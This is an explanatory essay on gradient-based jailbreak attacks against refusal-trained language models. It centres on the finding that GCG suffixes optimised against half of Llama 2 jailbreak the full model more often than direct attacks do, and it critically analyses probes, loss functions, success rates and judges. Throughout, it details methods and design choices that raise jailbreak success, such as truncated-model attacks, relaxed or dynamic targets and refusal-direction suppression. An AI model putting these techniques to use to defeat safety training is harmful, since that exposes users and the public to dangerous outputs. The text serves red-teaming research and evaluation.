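# Why attacking part of a language model can jailbreak it better than attacking the whole

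## Refusal training, gradient attacks and the ways a gradient can fail

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer requests. Part of that training, called refusal training, teaches the model to decline some requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a refusal-trained model comply with a request it would normally decline. Users found the first jailbreaks by hand, mostly through role-play and other tricks of wording. Since 2023 researchers have also found them reliably by computation. Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. They can use the gradient to search for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that, when added to the request, makes the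 model answer instead of refusing. An attack that needs the weights and gradients is called a white-box attack.

*Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts optimised against the first half of Llama 2, an open-weight model family that Meta released in 2023, jailbroke the full model 70% of the time. Prompts optimised against the full model succeeded only 22% of the time. Several things could explain the gap. The two attacks pursue different goals, their gradients pass through different numbers of layers, and both must turn a gradient into a changed word.

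### From text to the next word

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries for Llama 2). It then looks up a vector for each token, the embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2. The vectors pass through a stack of decoder layers, 32 of them in that model. Each position in the text has one running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving aside normalisation and the coding of word order, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's update at position *i* in two steps:

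*aᵢ* = *hᵢ* + Attn(*h₁*, …, *hᵢ*)

*hᵢ* (next layer) = *aᵢ* + MLP(*aᵢ*)

Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary entry. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them to sum to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

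Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so a vector halfway up the stack has the same dimension as the final one, and a researcher can stop the computation there and read it. Attention lets each position draw only on earlier ones, so only positions after the request have access to all of it. In a chat model, those positions hold fixed template tokens, ending with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Most studies of refusal use the vector at that last position because the model produces the first word of the reply from it.

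### What refusal training changes

Developers teach models to refuse by fine-tuning on sample replies, by reinforcement learning from human ratings, or by training directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In the models of 2023 and 2024, this training seemed to affect mainly the first few tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then compared the probabilities that the chat model and its base model, the version before refusal training, assigned to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

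In a further experiment, the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when forced to open its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". In another, supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised the refusal-trained models' rate of harmful completions from almost zero to over half. Training methods have since improved. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training scheme suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. Llama 2 lacks this protection later in the reply, which helps to explain why attackers have concentrated on the opening words of its replies.

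The change inside the network also looked simple at first. Arditi and colleagues computed a single direction by subtracting the average residual-stream vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. When they removed the component along this direction at every layer and position, 13 open chat models largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. Later work found more complexity. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal, although steering along any of them has much the same effect on behaviour. *HARC* (2026) separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and describes a role-play jailbreak that suppresses only the refusal direction, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

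### Reading harmfulness with a probe

The usual tool for finding information about harmfulness inside a language model is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen model's internal vectors. It computes a score *w·h + b*, where *h* is the vector from some layer, and *w* and *b* are fitted to labelled examples. The probe classifies a request as harmful if the score is above zero and harmless if it is below. If it accurately classifies new examples, a flat boundary in that layer's space separates the two kinds of request.

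That boundary appears early. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained weak classifiers (a linear one and a small network) on every layer of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At the embedding stage the classifiers did no better than chance, because before any attention has run the last position holds only a template token. Accuracy approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% after a few more. Classifiers trained on base models were about as accurate, so refusal training did not create the separation. It seems to have connected an existing distinction to a new reply. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) found probes over 95% accurate by the third layer of small models from 2024.

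Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured separation without a probe, using the silhouette score, which compares each vector's average distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. In all four models they tested, the score peaked before the last layer and then fell. They suggest that later layers mix in material for other tasks, and they conclude that the mechanism that decides between refusal and compliance need not span the whole network.

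It is unclear what these probes detect. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, then tested them on other datasets. The accuracy of one probe for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Within a dataset, counting words and short phrases worked nearly as well as probing. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent but kept the phrasing, the probes still flagged most of them.

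Zhou and colleagues took their harmful requests from benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the harmless ones, so their early-layer findings may partly reflect differences in style. Winninger and colleagues used harmful and harmless versions of the same sentence, which removes much of the difference in phrasing but leaves trigger words such as "hacking". Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present at a layer, not that later layers use it to decide whether to refuse. An attack can test whether they do by pushing the vector at that layer across the probe's boundary and checking whether the full model complies.

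### One step of GCG

Most of the attacks discussed here are based on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG is still a standard starting point. For example, in *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) broke a recent defence by keeping GCG's search but changing its objective.

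GCG starts from a request plus a meaningless suffix, and from a target string, a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target string:

*L* = −log *p*(target | request + suffix)

When the loss is lower, the model is more likely to begin its response by complying. The attacker hopes that once the model begins to comply, it will continue, and experiments by Qi and colleagues show why it often does.

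The search changes the suffix one token at a time, and the difficulty is that tokens are discrete. Nobody can move a word by 0.01. GCG gets a gradient anyway by writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a one at the token's own entry and zeros elsewhere. *ADAPT* (2026) explains why this is legitimate: looking up row *i* of the embedding table gives the same result as multiplying the table by the one-hot vector for *i*, and multiplication has a derivative where lookup has none. One backward pass through the network then yields, for every suffix position, a slope *g* for each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries. To first order, replacing token *a* by token *b* changes the loss by

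*L*(*b*) − *L*(*a*) ≈ *g_b* − *g_a*

Since *g_a* is the same for all candidates at a position, the most promising replacements are those with the most negative *g_b*. GCG shortlists a fixed number of them at each position.

Next it draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, each changing one token. It runs the model forward on each new suffix and computes the actual loss. The suffix with the lowest loss replaces the current one, and the cycle repeats. As Zou and colleagues describe the algorithm, it adopts the best suffix in the batch even if that suffix is worse than the current one, so the loss can rise between steps.

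A suffix of twenty tokens allows about 640,000 single swaps, far too many to try, so GCG uses the gradient only to pick out a few hundred worth trying. The gradient is a rough guide because it describes the loss only near the current embedding, while a swap jumps all the way to another one. But a bad estimate cannot make GCG accept a bad swap over a better one in the batch, because GCG compares them by their true loss, which it computes with forward passes. If the gradient carried no information, GCG would become a random search over swaps, which would be slower but could still make progress.

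AutoPrompt, an older method, uses the same gradients and exact scoring as GCG, but picks a single position in advance and tries replacements only there. In Zou and colleagues' tests on the Llama 2 7B chat model, AutoPrompt made the model produce an exact harmful string in 3% of cases and GCG did so in 57%, with equal batch sizes. The entire difference comes from how each search used its gradients. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) drops the backward pass and uses a linear map to estimate the gradient from the model's internal vectors. This substitution is tolerable because the method still scores candidates exactly.

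### Flat, noisy and masked gradients

A gradient can let a search down in more than one way, and a single variable *x* is enough to show how.

A **flat gradient** is too small, or rounded to zero, to guide a search. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and the search starts at *x* = −20. Increasing *x* raises *p*, but the slope is only about 0.000000002. Half precision, a 16-bit number format common on graphics processors, rounds this to zero. In this example, taking the logarithm fixes the problem, because the slope of log *p* at the same point is almost exactly 1. GCG's loss already contains that logarithm, but its gradient can still shrink on its way through the layers.

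A **noisy gradient** is large enough, but it poorly predicts how a real change of input will affect the loss. Take the loss *L*(*x*) = *x*² + 0.1 sin(100*x*), a wide bowl with a fine ripple on it. The ripple is only 0.1 high but very steep. At *x* = 1.03 the slope is about −5.8, and extrapolating from it predicts that moving left by 0.5 will raise the loss by 2.9. That move actually lowers the loss by 0.8. The slope is a reliable guide only for tiny steps, and swapping a token is a large step.

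A **masked gradient** is useless for finding adversarial inputs even though they exist. Suppose the loss is (*x* − 3)², and a defender rounds *x* to the nearest whole number before the model receives it. The loss becomes a staircase with zero slope on every step, so the gradient gives an attacker starting at *x* = 0 no direction to move. The loss is still lowest at *x* = 3, and the attacker can move toward it by ignoring the rounding and using the slope of the original curve, which is −6 at *x* = 0.

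"Flat" and "noisy" describe only the gradient, while "masked" also means that a successful input exists that the gradient fails to reveal. Measuring tiny slopes is therefore not enough to show masking; someone also has to find such an input.

The vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "obfuscated gradients" only for masking caused by a defence's design. It lists three kinds of obfuscated gradients: shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because of operations like the rounding above; stochastic gradients, which vary because the defence uses randomness; and gradients that vanish or explode over a very deep computation. It contrasts these with defences that learn during training to make gradients misleading. Refusal training has no rounding step or built-in randomness, so if it masks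 gradients, the learned kind of masking is more likely.

### A failed attack and a robust model

If a white-box attack uses its whole budget and the model still refuses, the experimenter has learned only that this search, with this starting point and this loss, found nothing. Calling the model robust is a much stronger claim, because it means that no permitted input works, and with twenty free tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ such inputs. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to rule out every successful attack, while an attacker needs to find only one.

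Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how much the two claims can differ. They searched by brute force for short token sequences that made GPT-2, a small older model, produce a rare next word. Each sequence they found gave them a test that was known to have a solution. They then ran two of the leading attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, to look for any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. When allowed to use ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

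GCG appeared a month later, and its results showed the same problem on a refusal-trained model. Against individual harmful requests on the Llama 2 7B chat model, Zou and colleagues recorded success rates of 0% for GBDA, 45% for AutoPrompt and 56% for GCG. The weights were identical in all three tests, so the model would have seemed secure if tested with GBDA alone. The 22% for the direct attack on Llama 2 is similarly weak evidence of security, because suffixes from the half-model attack show that many more successful inputs existed than the direct search found.

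### What counts as a success

All these percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of attacked requests judged successful, and they depend heavily on who or what does the judging. The simplest method searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Arditi and colleagues report that rate separately from a second one, for which another model checks whether the reply is actually unsafe, because a reply can avoid every stock phrase and still be incoherent or harmless. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that this happens often. Jailbreaks that get past refusal tend to make the model less capable, so earlier evaluation methods overstated their success. Phrase matching has also become less reliable because some newer models give a safe partial answer where older ones would have refused outright,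 and a phrase list counts that as a jailbreak.

Judges that assess a reply's content also make errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. The dedicated HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies (its recall), but only 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general chat models used as judges had a recall between 6% and 65%. Gao suggests multiplying a reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed harmful replies, so a full correction would also divide by recall. For one chat-model judge, with precision 0.94 and recall 0.17, the full correction would raise a reported 10% to about 54%. It assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same on a new attack, and they may well not.

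*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks automated judges against 6,642 human labels and finds that, on average, they do only slightly better than chance once attacks and target models vary. This probably understates their accuracy somewhat, because the annotators saw only replies that one automated judge had already flagged, which leaves out the easy refusals. Success rates were most inflated for attacks that sample thousands of variants per request and so collect the judge's false alarms. Standard GCG is less prone to this because it doesn't use the judge during its search.

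Test conditions can affect an ASR as much as the judge does. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in Llama 2 7B by editing its weights, and measured an ASR of 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 79.9% without it. For GCG on the same model, they list 34.5% on HarmBench requests, judged by the HarmBench classifier. Zou and colleagues reported 56% for GCG on that model, but they used their own requests and a looser criterion, a "reasonable attempt" at the task. ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare. It is much better to compare two attacks run on the same requests, with the same system prompt and judge, provided the replies they produce are similar enough for the judge to err equally on both.

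## The attack on half a model: method, results and limits

The 70% and 22% figures for Llama 2 come from the same study, which used the same judge and pool of requests for both. But the two attacks differed in more than one way, so the figures need a close look.

### Turning the first layers into a classifier

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues hypothesize that refusal training embeds a refuse-or-comply classifier in part of the model. To approximate it, they keep the model's first layers, drop the rest, and attach a linear probe to the vector at the last position of the prompt. A sigmoid function converts the probe's score to a number between 0 and 1, and a number above a chosen threshold means "refuse". They build these classifiers at many depths, up to the full set of layers.

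Most probes for harmfulness are trained on a dataset's own labels of harmful and harmless requests, but this one is trained on whether the model refused each request. The researchers gave each request to the full model, always taking the most probable next token, and had a second model label the reply as a refusal or not. If Llama 2 refused a harmless request, that request still counted as a refusal in the training data, because the aim was to copy the model's decisions, including its mistakes.

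The requests came from two collections. AdvBench, which accompanied the original GCG work, supplied 520 harmful instructions. A language model rewrote each as a harmless instruction with the same structure, and the researchers checked the results by hand. OR-Bench, a newer collection designed to expose models that refuse too much, supplied 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Within each collection, the researchers trained the probe on four fifths of the requests and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the split until they had tested the probe on every request.

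The attack then runs GCG on the truncated model, minimizing the distance between the probe's output and "comply" instead of the loss on a target string. The researchers give the resulting prompt to the full model and check whether it refuses. The search doesn't use the later layers, so a success means that the prompt transferred from the truncated model to the full one.

### What the probe's accuracy can show

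In every model tested, a probe on the first 20% of the layers already matched the model's decisions with an F1 score above 0.8. For Llama 2, that is about six layers of 32. F1 combines false alarms and misses in one number:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the refusals that the probe predicts correctly, FP its false predictions of refusal, and FN the refusals it misses.

An F1 of 0.8 doesn't show whether a probe has copied the refusal decision or only detects harmful topics or the phrasing that goes with them, which is the weakness Wang and colleagues found in other probes. Without any attack, Llama 2 refused 518 of the 520 harmful AdvBench instructions and 72 of the 520 harmless ones. A probe that perfectly separated harmful from harmless requests, with no information about the model's decisions, would therefore disagree with Llama 2 on only 74 of the 1,040 requests and score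 an F1 of 0.93. On OR-Bench, where Llama 2 refused 208 of 500 harmless requests, the same probe would still score 0.83.

Probes needed more of the model's layers when they were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. For Google's Gemma, a probe trained and tested on AdvBench reached an F1 of 0.9 with about 20% of the layers. When it was tested on OR-Bench instead, it needed about 50%. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting and use the harder test to set a lower bound on how many layers a good classifier needs.

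They argue that the classifier stops before the top of the model, partly because the silhouette score falls in the later layers. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and by a common rule of thumb 0.25 marks weak separation and 0.5 reasonable separation. Its curves had the same shape on both datasets and were consistently lower on OR-Bench. But the probes' F1 kept rising or levelled off in the later layers.

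The two measures can give different results because the silhouette score uses distance in all directions, while a probe uses only one direction. Suppose that refused and accepted requests form two tight groups, 2 units apart. The score is 1. Later layers then add unrelated material, so that any two vectors also lie 5 units apart in other directions. The distance within a group becomes 5, the distance between groups becomes √(5² + 2²) ≈ 5.39, and the score drops to about 0.07. A flat boundary still separates the groups perfectly. So the silhouette score can fall even if the refusal decision remains intact, or continues to develop, through the last layer.

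### Attacking the full models

For a baseline, the researchers ran ordinary GCG against each full model, with a separate target string for each request and 250 search steps. Besides Llama 2 and Gemma, they tested IBM's Granite 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. All the models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The last column below, calculated from the AdvBench success rate, shows the most that any better attack could add.

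| Model | Harmful AdvBench requests refused before the attack (of 520) | Direct ASR, AdvBench | Direct ASR, OR-Bench | Largest possible gain on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 518 | 22% | 12% | 78 points |
| Gemma | 490 | 62% | 67% | 38 points |
| Granite 3.1 | 487 | 91% | 88% | 9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 513 | 94% | 88% | 6 points |

The first version of the study, from January 2025, also covers Gemma 2, with 66% on AdvBench and 63% on OR-Bench.

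These rates are shares of all the harmful requests in each collection. Llama 2, for example, gave something other than a refusal to 113 of the 520 attacked AdvBench prompts. The count includes requests that a model would have answered without the attack. This makes little difference for Llama 2, which had two such requests, but they could account for up to 33 of Granite's 473 successes.

When the researchers reversed GCG to make Llama 2 refuse harmless requests, they succeeded 99% of the time on both datasets. Part of this success came from the model's existing bias toward refusal. Without any attack, Llama 2 already refused 14% of the harmless AdvBench requests and 42% of those in OR-Bench, and a string of gibberish may be enough to tip a model with such a bias. Still, searching through all 32 layers was difficult only when the goal was to make Llama 2 comply.

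### From the part to the whole

The truncated-model attack reached its 70% success rate on the full Llama 2 using the model's first 16 layers, which is half of them. For three of the models, transfer peaked above 70% when the classifier used close to 60% of the layers, which would be about 19 in Llama 2. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that a classifier with too few layers lacks information the attack needs, while extra layers include information unrelated to safety.

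A probe can detect something that correlates with refusal after six layers, but the gap between 20% and 60% shows that pushing the vector across the boundary there is a less reliable way to change the full model's behavior. Either the later layers also use other evidence, or the early probe relies on features of the dataset that have little to do with the decision to refuse.

Outside Llama 2, the case for attacking only part of the model is much weaker. The study plots the transfer rates for the other models but gives few exact figures. For Gemma, a transfer rate a little above 70% would be a modest improvement on the direct attack's 62%. For Granite and Qwen, the same rate would be clearly worse than the direct attack, which succeeded 91% and 94% of the time, and even perfect transfer would add only a few points. The study is also inconsistent about how general the effect is. In one passage,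 three models pass 70% near 60% depth, and in another, nearly all of them pass it at half depth. On these models, the truncated attack's reliable advantage is that it needs less memory and computing time. Ordinary GCG needed a 40-gigabyte data-centre graphics processor for every model, while half a model fits in under 20 gigabytes, which a high-end consumer card can handle. In the study's first version, direct attacks took about 3,000 GPU hours in total and attacks on the truncated models about 500.

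The researchers also tested transfer in the opposite direction by running the probes on prompts that had jailbroken a full model. For Llama 2, more than 95% of these prompts fooled any probe placed past the halfway point. For the other models, the rate settled between 60% and 80% on AdvBench and above 80% on OR-Bench. The Llama 2 result supports the idea that the probe tracks something the model uses. But the researchers had discarded the failed attacks before this test. If many suffixes that failed on the full model also fooled the probe, the 95% would be much weaker evidence.

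### Whether 70% and 22% measure the same thing

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many claims about which attack works better rely on success rates that are not comparable. This can easily happen when the rates have different denominators, which could be the case for the half-model result.

The 22% is a share of all 520 harmful requests. The 70% is what Noirot Ferrand and colleagues call a transferability rate, the proportion of adversarial inputs crafted on one model that the other misclassifies. "Adversarial inputs" could mean every prompt the search produced, or only the prompts that fooled the probe. If it means only those that fooled the probe, the 70% leaves out every failed search. If the search fooled the half-depth probe 60% of the time, the whole attack would succeed on about 42% of requests, plus any prompts that failed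 to fool the probe but happened to work on the full model. The advantage over 22% would disappear only if the search fooled the probe less than about 31% of the time, because 0.31 × 0.70 ≈ 0.22.

The wording elsewhere in the study favours the first reading. The researchers call the 70% an attack success rate. In their experiment on harmless requests, they find that the rate of fooling the probe equals the transfer rate on OR-Bench, and conclude that success on the full model depends entirely on success against the probe. That conclusion makes sense only if both rates count every attacked prompt. The 70% probably does too, although the researchers never state its denominator.

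The attacks on truncated models may have used fewer prompts than the direct attacks. The direct attacks took 3,000 GPU hours for 10,200 prompts (five models, two datasets, harmful and harmless requests), or about 18 minutes each. If each layer took the same time, 500 hours would allow roughly 3,400 attacks on half-size models. Divided among the same models, datasets and kinds of request, that leaves about 170 attacks for each curve of transfer against depth, and each curve has many points. Attacks on truncated models may have been faster than this estimate assumes, but probably not by enough to run every prompt at every depth. A rate of 70% measured on 30 prompts would have a margin of error of about 16 points, which is far too small to explain a gap of 48 points on Llama 2 but large enough to make the exact position of the peak uncertain.

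### A judge of refusal, not of harm

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used the same small classifier to produce the training labels and to determine which attacks had succeeded. They chose one that detects refusals because they wanted to know what type of answer the model gave, not whether the answer contained dangerous information. ProtectAI, the security company that trained the classifier, reports in its *Model Card for distilroberta-base-rejection-v1* that it is 98.9% accurate on its evaluation set, with a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 98.1%. ProtectAI also warns that the classifier may do badly on styles and topics missing from its training data.

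An appendix to the half-model study reports a test of the method on Llama 3.1 8B. With no attack at all, the judge counted 125 of the model's replies to the 520 harmful AdvBench instructions as compliance. The researchers think the judge more likely misread refusals than the model actually complied, because Meta had changed the tone of its refusals. The method was also a poor fit for Mistral 7B and Zephyr RMU, a model whose developers had removed dangerous knowledge. Zephyr RMU may go along with a harmful request but give a harmless answer, which this judge would still count as compliance.

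Llama 2 refuses in stock phrases, so missed refusals are unlikely to be the main problem. Replies that are neither refusals nor harmful are a bigger concern, because the two attacks may not produce them equally often. A target string usually restates the request, so a direct attack that produces the string has at least made the model state the right task. The truncated attack only has to move a vector to the "comply" side of a boundary. It can do that by garbling the request until the model interprets it as something harmless and answers that instead, which the judge would record as a jailbreak.

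*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) ran GCG on three open models of 0.5 to 20 billion parameters and found that checking only how a reply begins substantially overstated success, compared with having GPT-4o judge its meaning. A trained refusal classifier is better than such a check, but it also counts some harmless answers as successes. Such errors alone could explain the whole Llama 2 gap only if more than two thirds of the truncated attack's successes were harmless and all of the direct attack's were genuine, which seems unlikely. A milder imbalance that shrinks the gap without closing it seems quite plausible. Rescoring the saved replies with a judge of harm would show whether there is one.

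### A modest baseline

The direct attack might also have done better with an improved version of GCG or more steps. The researchers used standard GCG to avoid the heuristics that the published improvements add, and they stopped it after 250 steps. The original GCG experiments, which reached 56% on the same model, ran for 500 steps. With a single suffix optimised over 25 requests, they reached 84% on 100 new requests, which is higher than the truncated attack's 70%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a search through the whole of Llama 2 can achieve more than 22%.

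A longer run might not help both attacks equally. In the original experiments, suffixes optimised on one group of models transferred better to other models during the first half of the search, then worse as they overfitted to the models they were optimised on. A suffix built against half of Llama 2 could overfit to the probe in the same way, because it also has to transfer, while a direct attack does not. The 250-step budget may therefore have made the truncated attack look better, compared with the direct attack, than a longer run would. Measuring the size of this effect would require success rates for both attacks at several budgets.

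Despite these limits, the search on half the model found far more prompts that Llama 2 did not refuse than the search on the whole model did when both ran for the same fairly small number of steps. Each step also took less computation. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest the same may hold for models of 13 to 400 billion parameters, but they tested none above 9 billion.

### Goal and depth changed together

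Even if every number is right, the comparison doesn't show why the truncated attack does better, because that attack changes two things at once. It aims for a probe's classification of "comply" instead of a target string, and it halves the gradient's path from 32 layers to 16. Either change could produce the gain. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues credit the change of goal, arguing that "comply" covers every possible compliant reply and so gives the search more ways to succeed than one fixed sentence does.

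To separate the effect of the target string from the effect of depth, an experimenter could keep the string and use only half the model, but this is awkward because half a model has no trained way of turning its vectors into words. It is easier to keep the full model and replace the target string with a probe. The first version of the study reports in a single sentence that GCG fooled a probe on top of the entire model about as often as it jailbroke the model directly, which was about 20% of the time for Llama 2.

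The full-depth attack had the supposedly easier goal but did no better than the attack with a target string, which counts against the explanation by goal. The transfer curve also counts against it. Every truncated attack aims at a probe's verdict, so the kind of goal is the same at every depth, yet success still rises with depth to a peak and then declines. Something between the middle of the model and the top seems to hinder the search.

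The 20% measures something slightly different from the 22%, because it counts prompts that fooled the probe rather than prompts that jailbroke the model. If the probe missed real jailbreaks, the attack would look weaker than it is. But more than 95% of the prompts that jailbroke Llama 2 also fooled its deeper probes, so missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the 20%.

A numerical fault is harder to rule out. The loss passes the probe's score through a sigmoid and then takes a logarithm. In half precision, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once the score exceeds about 8. If the software computes the two steps separately, the gradient becomes zero, and every candidate swap that leaves the score that high receives the same capped loss. GCG then has neither a gradient nor differences in loss to guide its search. Vectors near the top of the model are usually longer and extreme scores more likely,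 so this fault would make the attack fail at full depth for reasons unrelated to refusal. PyTorch, which the researchers used, also offers a combined calculation that avoids the fault, and their description of the loss fits either method. Logging the probe's scores during the search would show whether this happened.

Some evidence also counts against a simple rule that shallower is better. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) replaced GCG's target string with losses that suppress the model's internal refusal direction. Suppressing it across all layers and positions worked better than suppressing it at one layer and position. The all-layer loss includes the last layers, so its gradient has to cross the whole network, but the attack still gained from including them. The larger models they tested resisted every version of the attack at the small compute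 budgets available to them.

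## What the attack aims at: an opening sentence, a verdict or an internal state

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues credit the success of their half-model attack to its broad goal. Other researchers have tested parts of this argument by attacking whole models with different goals. They found that the goal matters, but perhaps not because of its breadth.

### Three losses

For a request *x* and a suffix *s*, GCG's usual loss splits into one term per token of the target string *t*:

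*L*(string) = −log *p*(*t* | *x* + *s*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*tᵢ* | *x* + *s*, *t₁* … *tᵢ₋₁*)

An attack on a probe replaces the string with a classification. If *h* is the vector at the last position after some layer, and σ(*w·h* + *b*) is the probability that the probe assigns to refusal, the loss is

*L*(verdict) = −log(1 − σ(*w·h* + *b*))

A third kind of loss measures how far the model's vectors lie from a region that the attacker associates with compliance, added up over one or more layers *k*:

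*L*(state) = Σₖ *αₖ* · *d*(*hₖ*, *Eₖ*)

Here *Eₖ* is the region at layer *k*, *d* measures distance and *αₖ* is a weight. A simple choice for *d* is the squared length of the vector's component along the refusal direction, which is zero when the suffix has removed it.

The verdict loss is close to a special case of the state loss, since a linear probe divides the space in two and "comply" is one of the halves. The string loss differs more because it needs a pass through every layer and the output matrix, and it is the only one of the three that depends on the words of the reply. Computing the other two can stop at the deepest layer they use, but neither ensures that the reply is relevant to the request.

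### Where a fixed opening goes wrong

When an attack aims for a fixed opening sentence, its loss can favor a prompt that fails over one that works. Suppose one suffix makes a model comply half the time, with the compliant replies spread evenly over 1,000 opening sentences. If the target string is one of those sentences, its probability is 0.0005 and the loss is 7.6. Another suffix makes the model begin with the target string 60% of the time, but then refuse in the next sentence. Its loss is only 0.5, so GCG would keep this suffix and discard the first, even though only the first makes the model comply.

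Both errors occur in practice. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a suffix that makes Gemma 1.1 7B start with the target string more than 60% of the time, but the model then finishes the reply harmlessly. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of the opposite error. After GCG had jailbroken Llama 3 8B, the loss on the target string was still well above the 0.04 to 0.24 measured for the model's ordinary replies to harmless requests, so the model was apparently complying in words other than the target string.

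Averaging the loss over tokens can also hide the token that matters most. If the first token of a 20-token target has a probability of 2% and the rest are nearly certain to follow it, the average loss per token is only 0.2, yet the model will start differently 98% of the time. *Don't Say No* (2024) found that the suffix with the lowest loss was not the one that jailbroke the model most often, whether the judge was a list of refusal phrases or the HarmBench classifier. The paper attributes this mismatch to the averaging.

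Geisler and colleagues call a goal inconsistent if a better score doesn't guarantee a better attack. With such a goal, even a perfect search may end on a useless prompt. Both target strings and internal goals can have this fault. Winninger and colleagues attacked the internal vectors of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, and scored 160 candidate suffixes for a single request. The suffix with the lowest loss, 0.076, failed completely, while 92 others worked, and the best of them had a loss of about 0.11.

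### Making the target easier to reach

If a fixed opening rules out most successful prompts, relaxing it should help. Yang and colleagues describe all the prompts that jailbreak a model as one large region, and a search with a strict goal can reach only a small part of it. They identify two unnecessary restrictions. The reply must follow a pattern that the model would not produce on its own, and it must match every token of the target, including formatting such as line breaks and bold type.

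They removed the restriction on the pattern by adding an instruction to the prompt that tells the model how to begin its reply, and the restriction on the last tokens by computing the loss on only the first few tokens of the target. They optimised one adversarial string on 20 requests, tested it on 200, and repeated each experiment three times. They used the HarmBench classifier to evaluate the replies.

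| Instruction in the prompt | Loss on the first few tokens only | ASR, Llama 3 8B | ASR, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 31.5% | 50.8% |
| No | Yes | 25.8% | 20.7% |
| Yes | No | 51.0% | 81.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 85.2% | 77.8% |

Relaxing the loss on its own did not help. On Llama 2 it lowered the success rate by 30 points, probably because a prompt can produce the right first words without producing a jailbreak. The instruction accounts for the whole gain on Llama 2 and part of the gain on Llama 3, where the relaxed loss helped only when combined with the instruction.

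The instruction also doesn't broaden the goal in the way the argument about regions suggests, because the attack still aims at a fixed opening. Yang and colleagues report that models jailbroken this way reliably begin with the target string, so successful replies are more uniform than before. The search seems to have improved because the model became more likely to produce that string. On Llama 3, the standard deviation between runs was 27.6 points for the standard attack and 0.3 for the full method, so the easier target seems to have made the search depend less on luck.

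*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the target easier to reach by choosing it from the model's own replies, which the model already produces with reasonable probability. In each round, the attack samples several replies to the current adversarial prompt, discards those that are not harmful enough, and ranks the rest by harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and lack of refusal. The best reply becomes the target for the next few steps, and then the attack samples again.

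The attack succeeded on all 100 AdvBench requests against each of 40 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, it needed about 14 rounds of ten steps and just over seven suffix tokens. The best earlier gradient attacks had an average success rate of 53.2% on four of these models.

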